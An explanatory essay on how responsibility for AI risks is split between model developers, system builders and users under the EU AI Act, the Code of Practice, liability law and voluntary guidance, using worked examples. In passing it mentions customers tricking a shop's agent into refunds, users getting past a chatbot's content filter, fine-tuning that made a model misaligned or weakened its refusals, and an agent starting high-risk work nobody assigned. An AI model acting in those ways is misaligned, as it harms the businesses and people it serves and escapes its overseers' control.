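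The rules can assign the same risk to different parties, even in a simple case. Suppose the recruitment firm's system gives women lower scores than men with the same experience. The firm is responsible under the rule based on role, because it built the system and uses it. It is also responsible under the rule based on stated purpose, because only the firm said the model was for ranking CVs. The developer is responsible under the rule based on size of modification, because the firm wrote some instructions but didn't change any of the model's parameters. Both are responsible under the rule based on information and ability, because the developer can measure which occupations the model associates with men and the firm can compare its own applicants' scores.

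### The Berkeley rule

In guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, Barrett and colleagues assign risk management tasks according to information and ability. A company should take on the tasks for which it has "information, capability, or opportunity to develop capability sufficient for constructive action". It should also take on a task if its information or ability is substantially greater than that of others in the chain. They count this rule among the minimum expectations for anyone who follows their guidance, and recommend applying it at every other step too.

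A company needs to meet only one of these two conditions. Because the wording includes the "opportunity to develop capability", a developer that has never tested its model for bias can't refuse the task on the grounds that it has no test. The comparison with others covers tasks that nobody does well. For example, no one can reliably predict how a model will behave after further training, but the developer knows far more about the model than the online shop does, so the developer should try to predict it.

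Ability to act also depends on how many businesses a fix would help. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers trick the shop's agent out of €10,000 a year. The shop could have an employee approve every refund above €50, which would cost €3,000 a year in wages and prevent most of the losses. The developer could spend €6 million a year training the model to resist such tricks. That is far too much for one shop, but if 20,000 shops use the model, it comes to €300 each. The developer should probably do the training, and the shop should add the approvals if the remaining tricks would still cost it more than €3,000 a year. But the developer can only work this out if it knows roughly how many shops let the model issue refunds.

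The Berkeley rule fits general-purpose models well because it doesn't require anyone to know the final use in advance. Responsibility can move as companies learn more. If the developer discovers from its API traffic that thousands of firms are using its model to rank CVs, it may take on tasks that it didn't have at release.

The rule is less useful to a court, which would have to establish what each company knew and could have done. It is also voluntary, and a company that judges its own abilities may understate them. Fixed roles are cruder, but they don't let a company avoid responsibility by remaining ignorant.

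### Duties for models and duties for systems

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, with separate duties for providers of models and providers of systems. As the law firm Freshfields explains, the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models to document the model for the authorities, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models with public weights are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce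 systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Neither article requires the developer to look for unfair CV ranking unless it counts as a systemic risk, which is unlikely. Unfair ranking falls under the duties for systems, most of which apply only to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's web page on the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of such a use. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, keep records, explain the system to deployers, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate and secure.

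Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this case with software developers and compliance staff at a bank. They concluded that when a recruitment system uses another company's model without further training, the company that builds the system is responsible for its final compliance. The recruitment firm is therefore a provider even though it only wrote instructions. Its duties apply even if it never sells the system, because the Act also covers systems that a company builds for its own use. A model developer that sold a CV ranker itself would have both sets of duties.

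The firm is also a deployer. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, have a competent person oversee the system, monitor its performance, and tell people when the system is involved in decisions about them. The firm would be following its own instructions, so that requirement would be a weak check on it.

Some deployers also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), this duty applies from 2 December 2027, and the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template until January. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers. A city council that used software to rank CVs would need to do the assessment, but an ordinary recruitment firm using the same software wouldn't.

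Article 9 also requires a system's provider to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving adequate technical information. This is a bit like the Berkeley rule, but without its comparison between companies. If the recruitment firm can't reduce a risk in either way, Article 9 doesn't require the firm to manage it, and the Act doesn't automatically pass the risk to the model's developer.

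The shop has much lighter duties. Refunds aren't among the high-risk uses, so the shop mainly has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. It would have more duties if it let the agent decide which customers could pay in instalments, because assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use.

### How a customer becomes a provider

A company can also take over a provider's duties under Article 25. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways in which this happens:

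- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being responsible for that system, although it normally has to cooperate with the new provider. The shop built its own agent, so it wouldn't take over from another provider if it added credit decisions. But a shop that had bought the same agent from a supplier would become its provider by adding them.

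Substantial modification is harder to recognise. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department starts using the system to choose existing employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds an analysis of video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification, because the supplier never assessed the system for any of them.

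Schnurr then considers smaller changes. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it every year on recent applications, or lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. The supplier might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Each change could affect who gets a job, but it is uncertain whether the law would count it as substantial. That depends largely on what the supplier anticipated in its original assessment. By assessing less at the start, a supplier can therefore leave more of the later work, and possibly the legal responsibility, to its customers.

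Schnurr also describes a hospital where several systems pass results to each other. One estimates how risky an operation is for a patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how quickly to raise an alarm after surgery. The supplier of the first system improves its accuracy for elderly patients in an update that the supplier had planned and assessed. The estimates now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may work worse. The update probably isn't a substantial modification of the first system, and the second system hasn't changed, so nobody takes over any duties even though patients face a new risk.

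Article 25 also assumes that some person or company decides to change a system's purpose. But an agent with access to a company's software might begin high-risk work that nobody assigned. For example, a manager could ask it to "sort out next month's shifts", and it might start ranking employees by how reliable they seem. Schnurr thinks the rule about changed purposes fits such cases poorly and that the Commission may need to explain who is responsible.

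### Who decides what a general-purpose system is for

Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a system's purpose includes high-risk uses if its provider presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. The system then counts as high-risk, especially if the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. This can apply to a company that sells an assistant for every kind of office work, even if the company never names a high-risk use.

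Banning a use in the terms of service doesn't keep an assistant out of the high-risk category if the provider's other material suggests that use. An assistant whose terms forbid hiring decisions would still be high-risk if its website showed a recruiter with a ranked list of applicants. The provider has to describe the limits clearly and concretely in all its material, from technical documentation to advertising.

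The opposing view is that the user defines the purpose and should therefore manage its risks. A spreadsheet does not become a hiring system because some firms use it to rank applicants. The user chooses the task, knows whom it affects and can stop at any time. Otherwise, the seller of a general assistant would have to manage the risks of hiring, policing, border control and exam marking for customers it does not know.

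A language model will rank CVs in response to one sentence, using criteria that came from its training. The comparison with a spreadsheet is therefore fair only up to a point, since a spreadsheet can't rank anyone until someone decides what to count and writes a formula. The model's developer can easily foresee that people will ask it for such rankings, and can influence how it responds.

Letting the user define the purpose also has an awkward consequence for users. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. Staff in the personnel department still rank applicants themselves, but they have the assistant summarise CVs and sometimes compare candidates' skills. If this counts as a change of purpose, the company has become the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without anyone in management noticing. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary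 users into providers. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported the series to which the paper belongs, though they aren't responsible for its contents.)

The Act has an exception for systems that do only minor or preparatory work within a high-risk area. But Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exception could be narrower than many providers expect.

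When a recruitment firm buys a finished assistant and uses it to rank CVs, who owns the risk can depend on what the seller wrote about the assistant's uses. If the seller had consistently excluded hiring, the firm has changed the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider. If the seller had offered the assistant for everything, it was already high-risk under the draft guidelines, so the firm can't have turned it into a high-risk system. The seller then remains the provider and the firm is only a deployer, unless the firm puts its own name on the assistant or substantially modifies it. A firm that builds its own system on a bare model, like the firm in the running example, is the provider in either case, because these guidelines classify systems rather than models.

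The Commission's position seems right for a company that advertises a use it has formally banned, but it is harder to defend for one that sells a good assistant and says little about hiring. Sellers will probably respond by excluding high-risk uses everywhere, and some customers will carry on regardless. Those customers would then have the provider's duties and little help, because the Act does not require the original provider to cooperate if it clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

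The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies could comment on the draft until 23 July 2026, and the compliance software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission also promised separate guidelines for 2026 on responsibilities along the chain and on substantial modification. As of early December 2026, the May draft still seems to be the latest, and the guidelines on Article 25 don't seem to have appeared.

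The EU amended the Act in 2026, giving companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for listed uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and by October only one, on quality management, had appeared.

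The recruitment firm could therefore rank CVs throughout 2026 and most of 2027 without having to meet any of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, though it would still have to obey data protection and discrimination law. Article 111 also exempts private companies' systems that were in use before a cut-off date, until someone significantly changes their design.

### The one-third rule

A company that retrains a model might become the provider of a new model, with duties under Article 53 and perhaps Article 55. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission says this should happen only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. To make that easier to judge, it offers a rule of thumb. The company becomes a provider if

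Computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original model

Suppose the online shop downloads a model with 70 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate for the number of calculations is

Calculations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the original model, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 calculations. One third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. The shop trains the model on 100,000 old customer chats of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 300 million tokens. That takes about 1.3 × 10^20 calculations, or 0.002% of the original training. The shop would need nearly 17,000 times as many calculations to become a model provider.

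A company may not know how much computing power the original developer used. If it can't estimate the figure either, it compares its own training with a third of 10^25 calculations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other model. The model in the example is below 10^25, so a company that doesn't know the figure would probably apply the lower limit, about 3.3 × 10^22. This is roughly a sixtieth of the limit for a company that knows the real figure, so modifiers have a good reason to ask for it. The shop's own training is far below both limits.

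A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes, such as the new training data.

The main criticism is that computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's risks have changed. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on only 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example had 500 tokens, the same training on the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1.3 × 10^18 calculations, less than a millionth of the limit. Giving a model new instructions or tools requires no training, and averaging two models takes hardly any computing power.

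The limit also rises with the amount of training used for the original model, so customers can change a heavily trained model more before anyone treats them as providers. If three companies modify the same model one after another, and each adds 30% of the original amount of training, each stays below the limit on its own, though together they have nearly doubled the training.

The one-third rule still has advantages. A company can calculate how much computing power it will use before it starts, whereas thoroughly testing the modified model might cost more than the training. It would also make little sense to give a company with two engineers the same duties as a laboratory that trains the most advanced models. The Commission calls the rule indicative and expected few modifiers to meet it at first. A better version might keep the rule and add a short list of changes that always count, such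 as deliberately removing the model's refusals.

### When the developer broke data protection law

A company can inherit a problem that arose before it used the model. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board considered what happens when a company uses a model that another developer unlawfully trained on personal data.

The answer depends first on whether the model still contains personal data. The Board treats a model as anonymous if the likelihood that someone could extract people's data from it, either directly or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. If the developer made the model anonymous before anyone else used it, the developer's earlier breach doesn't make the later use unlawful. The recruitment firm would still have to handle its applicants' CVs lawfully.

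If personal data remain in the model, a company that uses it should assess whether the developer obtained and used the data lawfully. The company should consider where the data came from and whether an authority or a court has already found a breach. The assessment can be less detailed when the risks to the people whose data are in the model are smaller. For high-risk systems, the provider has to declare that the system complies with data protection law, but the Board says this declaration isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

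This is nearly the reverse of the Berkeley rule. The Board doesn't excuse the developer, so both companies own the risk. But the developer knows what it collected, while the recruitment firm may have only a public summary and a search for court cases to go on. The shop also has a practical reason to care, because in a serious case an authority could order the developer to erase the model, and the shop would then need a new one for its agent.

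### Who pays for damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The patient who receives penicillin because a summary left out her allergy could claim from the medical software company as the manufacturer of the tool. If a defect in the model made the tool defective, she could also claim from the model's developer as the manufacturer of a component. If both are liable, she can demand the full amount from either, and the companies can argue afterwards about how to split it. They can't use a contract to exclude their liability to her.

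It may be hard to show that the model was defective. All language models leave things out when they summarise, and the medical software company could have copied allergies straight from the record. A court might well decide that only the tool was defective. But courts can presume a defect if, for example, a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. They also consider how people could reasonably be expected to use a product, so the label "for handovers only" wouldn't fully protect a company that knew about other uses.

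A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. A small change could be enough if it creates a new danger, since there is no one-third rule here.

The directive does less for the people in the other two examples. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. An applicant unfairly rejected because of the ranking can't claim under it for discrimination alone, and a customer can't claim for a refund that never came. A patient who lost her insurance because of an invented diagnosis couldn't claim either if her loss was only financial. They have to rely on other laws, such as national rules on discrimination and contracts. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault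 in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Owners inside one company

Even when the law names a company, someone there has to do the work. Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice applies to the few companies whose models have systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses its three measures and concentrates on Measure 8.1, which divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

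| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks themselves, including serious incidents | The head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking how they manage the risks | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole arrangement works | The head of internal audit, sometimes with outside auditors |

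Suppose a team wants to release a model that nearly reached a danger tier for hacking. The head of product owns the risk and has to show that the safeguards are good enough. The chief risk officer reviews the evidence and must not also run research or product development, since a person with a launch date to meet might judge the safeguards too leniently. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own procedure, and the board committee supervises all of them.

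Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A chief risk officer with too few staff and no computers to run tests on would be responsible for risks they could not manage. Measure 8.3 requires the company to promote a healthy attitude to risk.

This is sensible, and the Commission's report compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. But it covers only systemic risks, so a developer could comply fully without making anyone responsible for a pattern of bias in CV ranking. It also applies only within the developer's own company. The recruitment firm may have eight employees, and the person who wrote the model's instructions may be the only one who could check them.

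### Two owners or none

The next table applies the four rules to risks that involve more than one company. Except in the last column, "owner" means the company that would have to deal with the risk if regulators used only that column's rule.

| Risk | By role | By stated purpose | By size of modification | By information and ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer tricks the shop's agent into a refund | Shop | Shop | Developer | Both |
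| A new version of the hosted model changes the firm's CV scores | Recruitment firm | Recruitment firm | Developer | Both |
| The shop's retraining weakens the model's refusals | Shop | Shop | Developer | Mostly the shop |
| A hundred firms with the same model reject the same applicant | Each firm, for its own system | Each firm, for its own system | Developer | Mostly the developer |

Shared ownership is often reasonable, since the developer can make the model harder to trick while the shop limits what the agent can pay out. But each may leave the work to the other, as happened with the invented court cases. A contract could prevent this by stating who tests the model against tricks, who sets the refund limit, and how quickly each must tell the other about a new trick.

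Article 25(4) requires some agreements of this kind. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that it covers third parties that supply systems, tools, services or components for high-risk systems. The recruitment firm could use it to demand help from its suppliers when a new version of the model changes the scores, but the shop couldn't because its agent isn't high-risk.

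The EU's rules can leave no one responsible for a risk that comes from retraining the agent. Suppose the shop's training on customer chats causes the model to explain how to commit fraud. The developer supplied a different model, which refused such requests. The shop used far too little computing power to become the provider of the new one. Its agent isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't require the shop to test it for refusals either. The Berkeley rule would clearly assign the risk to the shop, because the shop knows that it retrained the model and can easily run the tests, but that rule is voluntary.

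The applicant whom a hundred firms reject has a similar problem, because each firm has duties only for its own system. Barrett and colleagues at least ask developers to identify whether a model could cause serious harm through correlated failures across many deployments, including correlated bias and discrimination. A developer that hosts the model could test it on the same few thousand CVs under the instructions of many consenting customers, then count the applicants rejected in every case. A developer that had released the weights would first have to identify the hundred firms.

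## Passing information between developers and users of a model

Assigning a risk to a company does little good if the company doesn't know about it. In the example of the hospital's letters to insurers, the developer may know that the model tends to drop details from long documents, the medical software company knows how long the notes are, and only the hospital knows about the letters.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge is split along the whole chain from developers to users. Developers know the limitations of their models but not how people will use them. The companies that adapt a model work closest to where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. Users understand best what would happen if the AI failed, but may never hear of faults found further up the chain.

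Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a user may not hear of a risk. A supplier may keep it confidential, may not have noticed it, or may have supplied a part that causes trouble only in combination with another part. Better documentation would help when a supplier is keeping a risk confidential. But a supplier can't document a risk it hasn't noticed, so someone also has to watch the finished system and report problems to the developer.

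Agents make it harder for developers and users to pass information to each other, because the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that agents widen the existing gaps in knowledge between model developers, system builders and deployers. For example, an online shop that uses an agent to handle refunds may not know what steps the agent will take.

### What the EU's form gives a downstream developer

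The EU's main tool for passing information from model developers to the downstream developers who build on their models is the *Model Documentation Form*, part of the Code of Practice. Crosses beside each row show who may see the answer: the EU's AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. A company that signs the Code must offer downstream developers the rows marked for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office and national authorities get theirs only if the AI Office asks and gives a legal basis and a purpose.

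| Subject | What downstream developers get | What only authorities can get |
|---|---|---|
| Size and design | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion parameters, and about 20 words on the architecture | A more exact size (AI Office only), and the main design choices with reasons |
| Training data | Types of data, broad sources such as web crawling, and how the developer cleaned the data | How the developer obtained the data, which languages and regions they cover, and measures against bias |
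| Training process | Nothing | Methods, duration, computing power and energy |
| Use | Intended or restricted uses, suitable types of system, usage policy and type of licence | Little more than the licence itself |
| Integration | The hardware, software and other technical means required | Nothing |

Two of the withheld rows would be very useful to the recruitment firm. It would want to know what the developer did about bias and, if it ranks CVs in Polish, how much Polish the training data contained. To apply the one-third rule, a company that retrains a model also needs to know how much computing power the original training used, but under the form only authorities receive that figure.

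The form also has no row for test results, so the firm could read every line meant for it and still not know how often the model misreads a CV.

The firm can ask the developer for more information. Measure 1.2 of the Code, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, requires a developer to answer a downstream developer's request within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The information must be necessary for understanding the model's capabilities and limitations or for meeting duties under the AI Act. The firm could make a good case on either ground for requesting the share of Polish text. But the developer can still withhold trade secrets, and the firm can't easily judge whether something it hasn't seen is a trade secret.

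This right belongs to companies that build systems. The hospital only uses a system, so it has to get the information through the medical software company. The exemption for most free, open-source models also covers the form, but anyone who downloads such a model can at least test it freely.

### Stated uses, usage policies and contracts

The row for intended uses gives a developer about 200 words to describe either the uses it intends or the ones it restricts. The suggested examples include translation, data analysis, customer support and a "variety of natural language tasks". A developer could truthfully list all of these and still tell the recruitment firm almost nothing. If the developer lists only restricted uses and hiring isn't among them, the firm can't tell whether the developer tested the model for hiring or never thought about it.

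Model cards often have a section on intended and unsuitable uses too, but as the figures from Hugging Face showed, few cards contain much about risks. An exclusion is much more useful with a reason. "Not for hiring" mostly protects the developer, whereas "In our tests the model gave lower scores to CVs with foreign degrees" would give the firm something to check, even if it used the model for hiring anyway.

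A usage policy goes further than a model card because customers have to accept it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers on what they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators, five of which concern usage policies. All 13 developers meet two of those five by publishing who may use their model and for what. They earned about half of the available points on the other three, which cover how companies enforce the policy, how often they do so and how it differs between regions. Customers may therefore read a policy without being able to learn whether the developer enforces it.

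All 13 also publish terms of use. Wan and colleagues note that these set out how liability passes between developers, deployers and users, which helps a developer defend itself in court. Suppose the terms allow medical summaries only if a clinician checks each one. If a summary omits an allergy, the developer can point to this clause. The clause moves some of the legal risk to the software company, and perhaps to the hospital, but gives the doctor no information about which details the model tends to omit.

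A recruitment firm could negotiate a contract that gives it a month's notice before the developer changes the model, access to the old version during that month, and test results for CVs in Polish. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires written agreements of roughly this kind for high-risk systems. The AI Office may draft voluntary model terms, which would help small companies that can't afford a lawyer. Punzi and colleagues report that it hasn't yet published any.

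A network of public buyers drafted model clauses for buying AI in 2023 with the European Commission's support, and a British society for technology lawyers also offers sample clauses. Still, a firm with eight employees has little leverage over a developer with thousands of customers, and may have to accept the developer's standard terms or choose another model.

### What the builder of a CV ranker needs

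Punzi and colleagues' analysis of recruitment shows how much information a high-risk system requires. They split the AI Act's technical requirements for such systems into 94 checklist items and wrote 488 questions to help a company collect evidence for each item. If an answer took 15 minutes on average (a figure assumed here for illustration), one person would need about 122 hours, or three working weeks, to answer them all.

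Their example system extracts information from CVs and job adverts, turns it into a form that a computer can compare, scores each applicant and produces a shortlist. A person makes the final decision. The system uses another company's model at several of these steps, and the evidence available depends partly on whether that model is open:

| What the firm has to document | Evidence it can gather with most models | Extra evidence with an open model |
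|---|---|---|
| Whether scores could discriminate | Comparisons across groups; tests with varied applicant profiles | Results on benchmark datasets |
| Which parts of a CV it assumes predict good work | Its instructions to the model; tests that remove one item from a CV | How much each feature contributes to the score |
| How the system arrives at a score | Its own measures of ranking quality and fairness; the supplier's model card | Details of the scoring algorithm |
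| Whether a change in the model could cause errors | Version records; alerts for unusual scores; a fallback system | Tests that catch new errors after a change |

The division isn't strict, since a firm can run a benchmark on a hosted model too. But the table shows that the firm can do quite a lot without the developer. For example, it could delete a two-year career break from 200 CVs and see whether the scores rise. If they rose by half a point on average, the firm would know that the model penalises career breaks, even if the developer hadn't documented it.

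The main things the firm can't work out from outside are why the model behaves this way and whether it will keep doing so. The documentation for authorities includes the developer's training methods, the details of its data and the reasons for its design choices. Punzi and colleagues think that access to this fuller version would help system builders meet their duties. As things stand, a national authority checking the firm's system could get information about the model that the firm never received, even though the firm is legally responsible for the system.

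The information gap also affects the applicant. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that involve high-risk systems. A rejected applicant who asks for one might learn that her score was 6.2 and the cut-off was 6.5, but not why she scored 6.2. Open weights don't fully solve this, because it is hard to work out why a large model produced a particular score even with access to its parameters.

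Punzi and colleagues developed the questions with one bank and haven't yet tested whether companies that use them build better systems. The 488 questions are good evidence of what a careful builder would want to know, but weaker evidence of how often missing information leads to harm, because a firm might answer only 300 of them and still have a fair system.

### Monitoring after release

Developers also need information from users. Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's Code covers post-market monitoring, in which the developer keeps gathering evidence about a model after release to check whether its case for releasing the model still holds. The measure applies only to models with systemic risk.

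The Code gives eleven examples of how a developer can monitor a model in use. The developer can collect feedback from users, set up an anonymous reporting channel, pay people who find flaws, or talk regularly with people whom the model affects. It can watch public forums, software repositories and known malware to see how people use the model. It can also analyse logs in ways that protect privacy, and record cases in which someone broke the usage policy. The developer has to consider these methods but doesn't have to use them all. But if it builds its own products on the model, it must monitor the model in those products.

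The developer must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't sue them for publishing what they find if they follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is probably one of the more valuable parts of the measure, because outside evaluators may try uses that the developer's staff wouldn't think of.

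Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents. The deadline for a developer's first report depends on what the model helped to cause:

- **Two days:** serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **Five days:** a serious cybersecurity breach
- **Ten days:** a death
- **Fifteen days:** serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

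The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in it. Until the incident is resolved, the developer updates the report at least every four weeks. The developer then sends a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

These deadlines start only when the developer learns that its model was involved. Suppose a patient dies on 1 March after a summary omits her penicillin allergy. The hospital investigates and tells the medical software company on 20 March, and the company tells the developer on 10 April. The developer can report on 20 April, 50 days after the death, and still meet the ten-day deadline. If the hospital concludes that a doctor made a mistake and never mentions the summary, the developer may have nothing to report.

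The Code deals with this partly by requiring developers to tell downstream companies and users about any direct reporting channels. Developers also have to look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. Such a search is more likely to find a spectacular failure than a small omission, such as a line missing from a patient's notes.

The last deadline on the list is also relevant to the recruitment firm. Unfair CV ranking will rarely count as a systemic risk, but it could break equality laws and so qualify as a serious incident. The developer of an advanced model might therefore have to report a case of discrimination that it was not required to look for before release.

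### Grouping conversations by use

A developer that runs its own chatbot can study how people use it without waiting for reports. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic used to analyse one million conversations from the Free and Pro versions of its Claude.ai service. AI models read the conversations so that employees don't have to, and the tool shows people only patterns across many chats.

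Anthropic contrasts Clio with ordinary safety tests, which require someone to know in advance what to look for. Clio reduces conversations to general topics, removes personal details and groups similar topics. Suppose one person asks for a politer version of a letter about a hip operation, another wants help appealing against an insurer's refusal, and a third pastes in a doctor's notes and asks for a one-page letter. A tool like this could group all three as "letters to health insurers", even if nobody at the company had thought of that use.

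The most common broad uses were coding, writing and research. People also asked for advice on hairstyles and for help with Git, a program that tracks changes to code. *What LLM Users Want* reports that Clio also found large-scale violations of Anthropic's usage policy. Many users had found ways around the company's safety filter for sexually explicit role-play. The filter had wrongly flagged some groups of conversations and missed others that it should have caught. A developer could use such findings to correct the filter and to find new uses.

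The sample has a big gap, however, because Free and Pro are plans for people who use the chatbot directly. It wouldn't include the recruitment firm's system, the hospital's tool or the shop's agent. It might include a recruiter pasting CVs into the chatbot, but not a company's software sending 10,000 of them overnight.

Grouping is also bad at finding rare uses. If a tool shows only groups of at least 1,000 conversations (an invented threshold), a use must make up at least 0.1% of a million conversations to appear. In the earlier example, five of 100 million users wanted to build a chemical weapon. A random sample of a million users would have only about a 5% chance of including any of them. Developers still need capability tests and targeted monitoring for such cases. Grouping works much better for ordinary uses that nobody foresaw, which fixed lists are worst at covering.

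Anthropic has since let outsiders ask their own questions. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a project with independent researchers, including METR, which evaluates AI models, and a team at Oxford. Nearly half of the conversations contained some friction between the user and the model, though this often led users to explain more clearly what they wanted. METR's early findings suggest that newer coding models may save people more time than older ones.

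Anthropic kept the raw conversations instead of giving them to the researchers, ran the analyses on its own computers, and reviewed every result before releasing it. This arrangement protects users and is better than having only the company choose the questions, but outsiders still have to trust that the company didn't hold back an awkward result.

### From a new use to a catalogue entry

Suppose a developer's analysis shows that 0.4% of conversations are about ranking job applicants, a use that isn't on its list. The developer now knows how common this use is, which is one of the missing numbers it needed to add up the risk across all uses. It can't yet estimate the harm, because it doesn't know how many people read past the top of the ranking.

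If monitoring revealed discrimination in hiring, it would become a candidate systemic risk under the Code, because monitoring results feed into the open search for such risks under Measure 2.1. A material change in how people use a model is also grounds for updating the report to the AI Office if it seriously undermines the company's case for release.

CV ranking will probably drop off the list again, because it is unlikely to meet the legal definition of systemic risk. The developer's report must still describe how people have used the model, so the AI Office might learn about the CV ranking. But none of these steps requires the developer to warn recruitment firms.

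A developer could do that voluntarily without much trouble by adding CV ranking to a public catalogue, running the swapped-name tests, publishing the results and asking customers who rank CVs to report problems. Most importantly, someone has to be responsible for looking at the chart of popular uses and asking what could go wrong, because a use won't get a catalogue entry until a person does this.

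Measure 10.1 of the Code requires developers to document how others build the model into systems, but only "insofar as" they are aware of it. The Code therefore also gives developers a reason not to ask their customers, since they have less to document if they don't know.

### What the developer can see

How much a developer can learn depends on how customers get the model. Between the developer's own service and downloaded weights is a third route, the cloud reseller, a large computing company that offers other developers' models to its own customers. What the developer sees there depends on its contract with the reseller, so the middle column is only a rough guide:

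| What the developer wants to know | Its own hosted service | Cloud reseller | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people ask the model | Yes, within its privacy promises | Only if the reseller shares it | No |
| Which companies use it | Its direct customers | Perhaps only the reseller | Mostly those that say so publicly |
| How much they use it | Yes | Probably totals for billing | No, only downloads |
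| What happens to the output | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

A developer can learn little from download counts about how a model is used. One company could download the model once and send it a million requests a day, while a thousand students could download it and never open it. The developer can also search forums and look at adapted versions that people have published, but a company that uses the model to rank CVs on its own computers has no reason to publish anything.

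The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, concludes that developers with their own hosted services can track how and why people use a model without compromising privacy. Companies report less about open models because the guidance on reporting is hard to put into practice. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* warns that a company can release a model's weights and still disclose little about downstream use.

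Even a willing developer can have difficulty getting usage information from business customers. IBM and Writer, which sell models mainly to other companies, told Wan and colleagues that they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what.

### How much companies publish

The average score in the latest edition of the Transparency Index, published in December 2025, was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies became that much more secretive. But companies did cooperate less. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

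On the 36 downstream indicators, companies scored 17.8 on average. They did well on usage policies and advice for customers, and badly on what happens once people use the model:

| Company | Usage data | Impact | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% |
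| Meta | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 25% | 29% | 43% |

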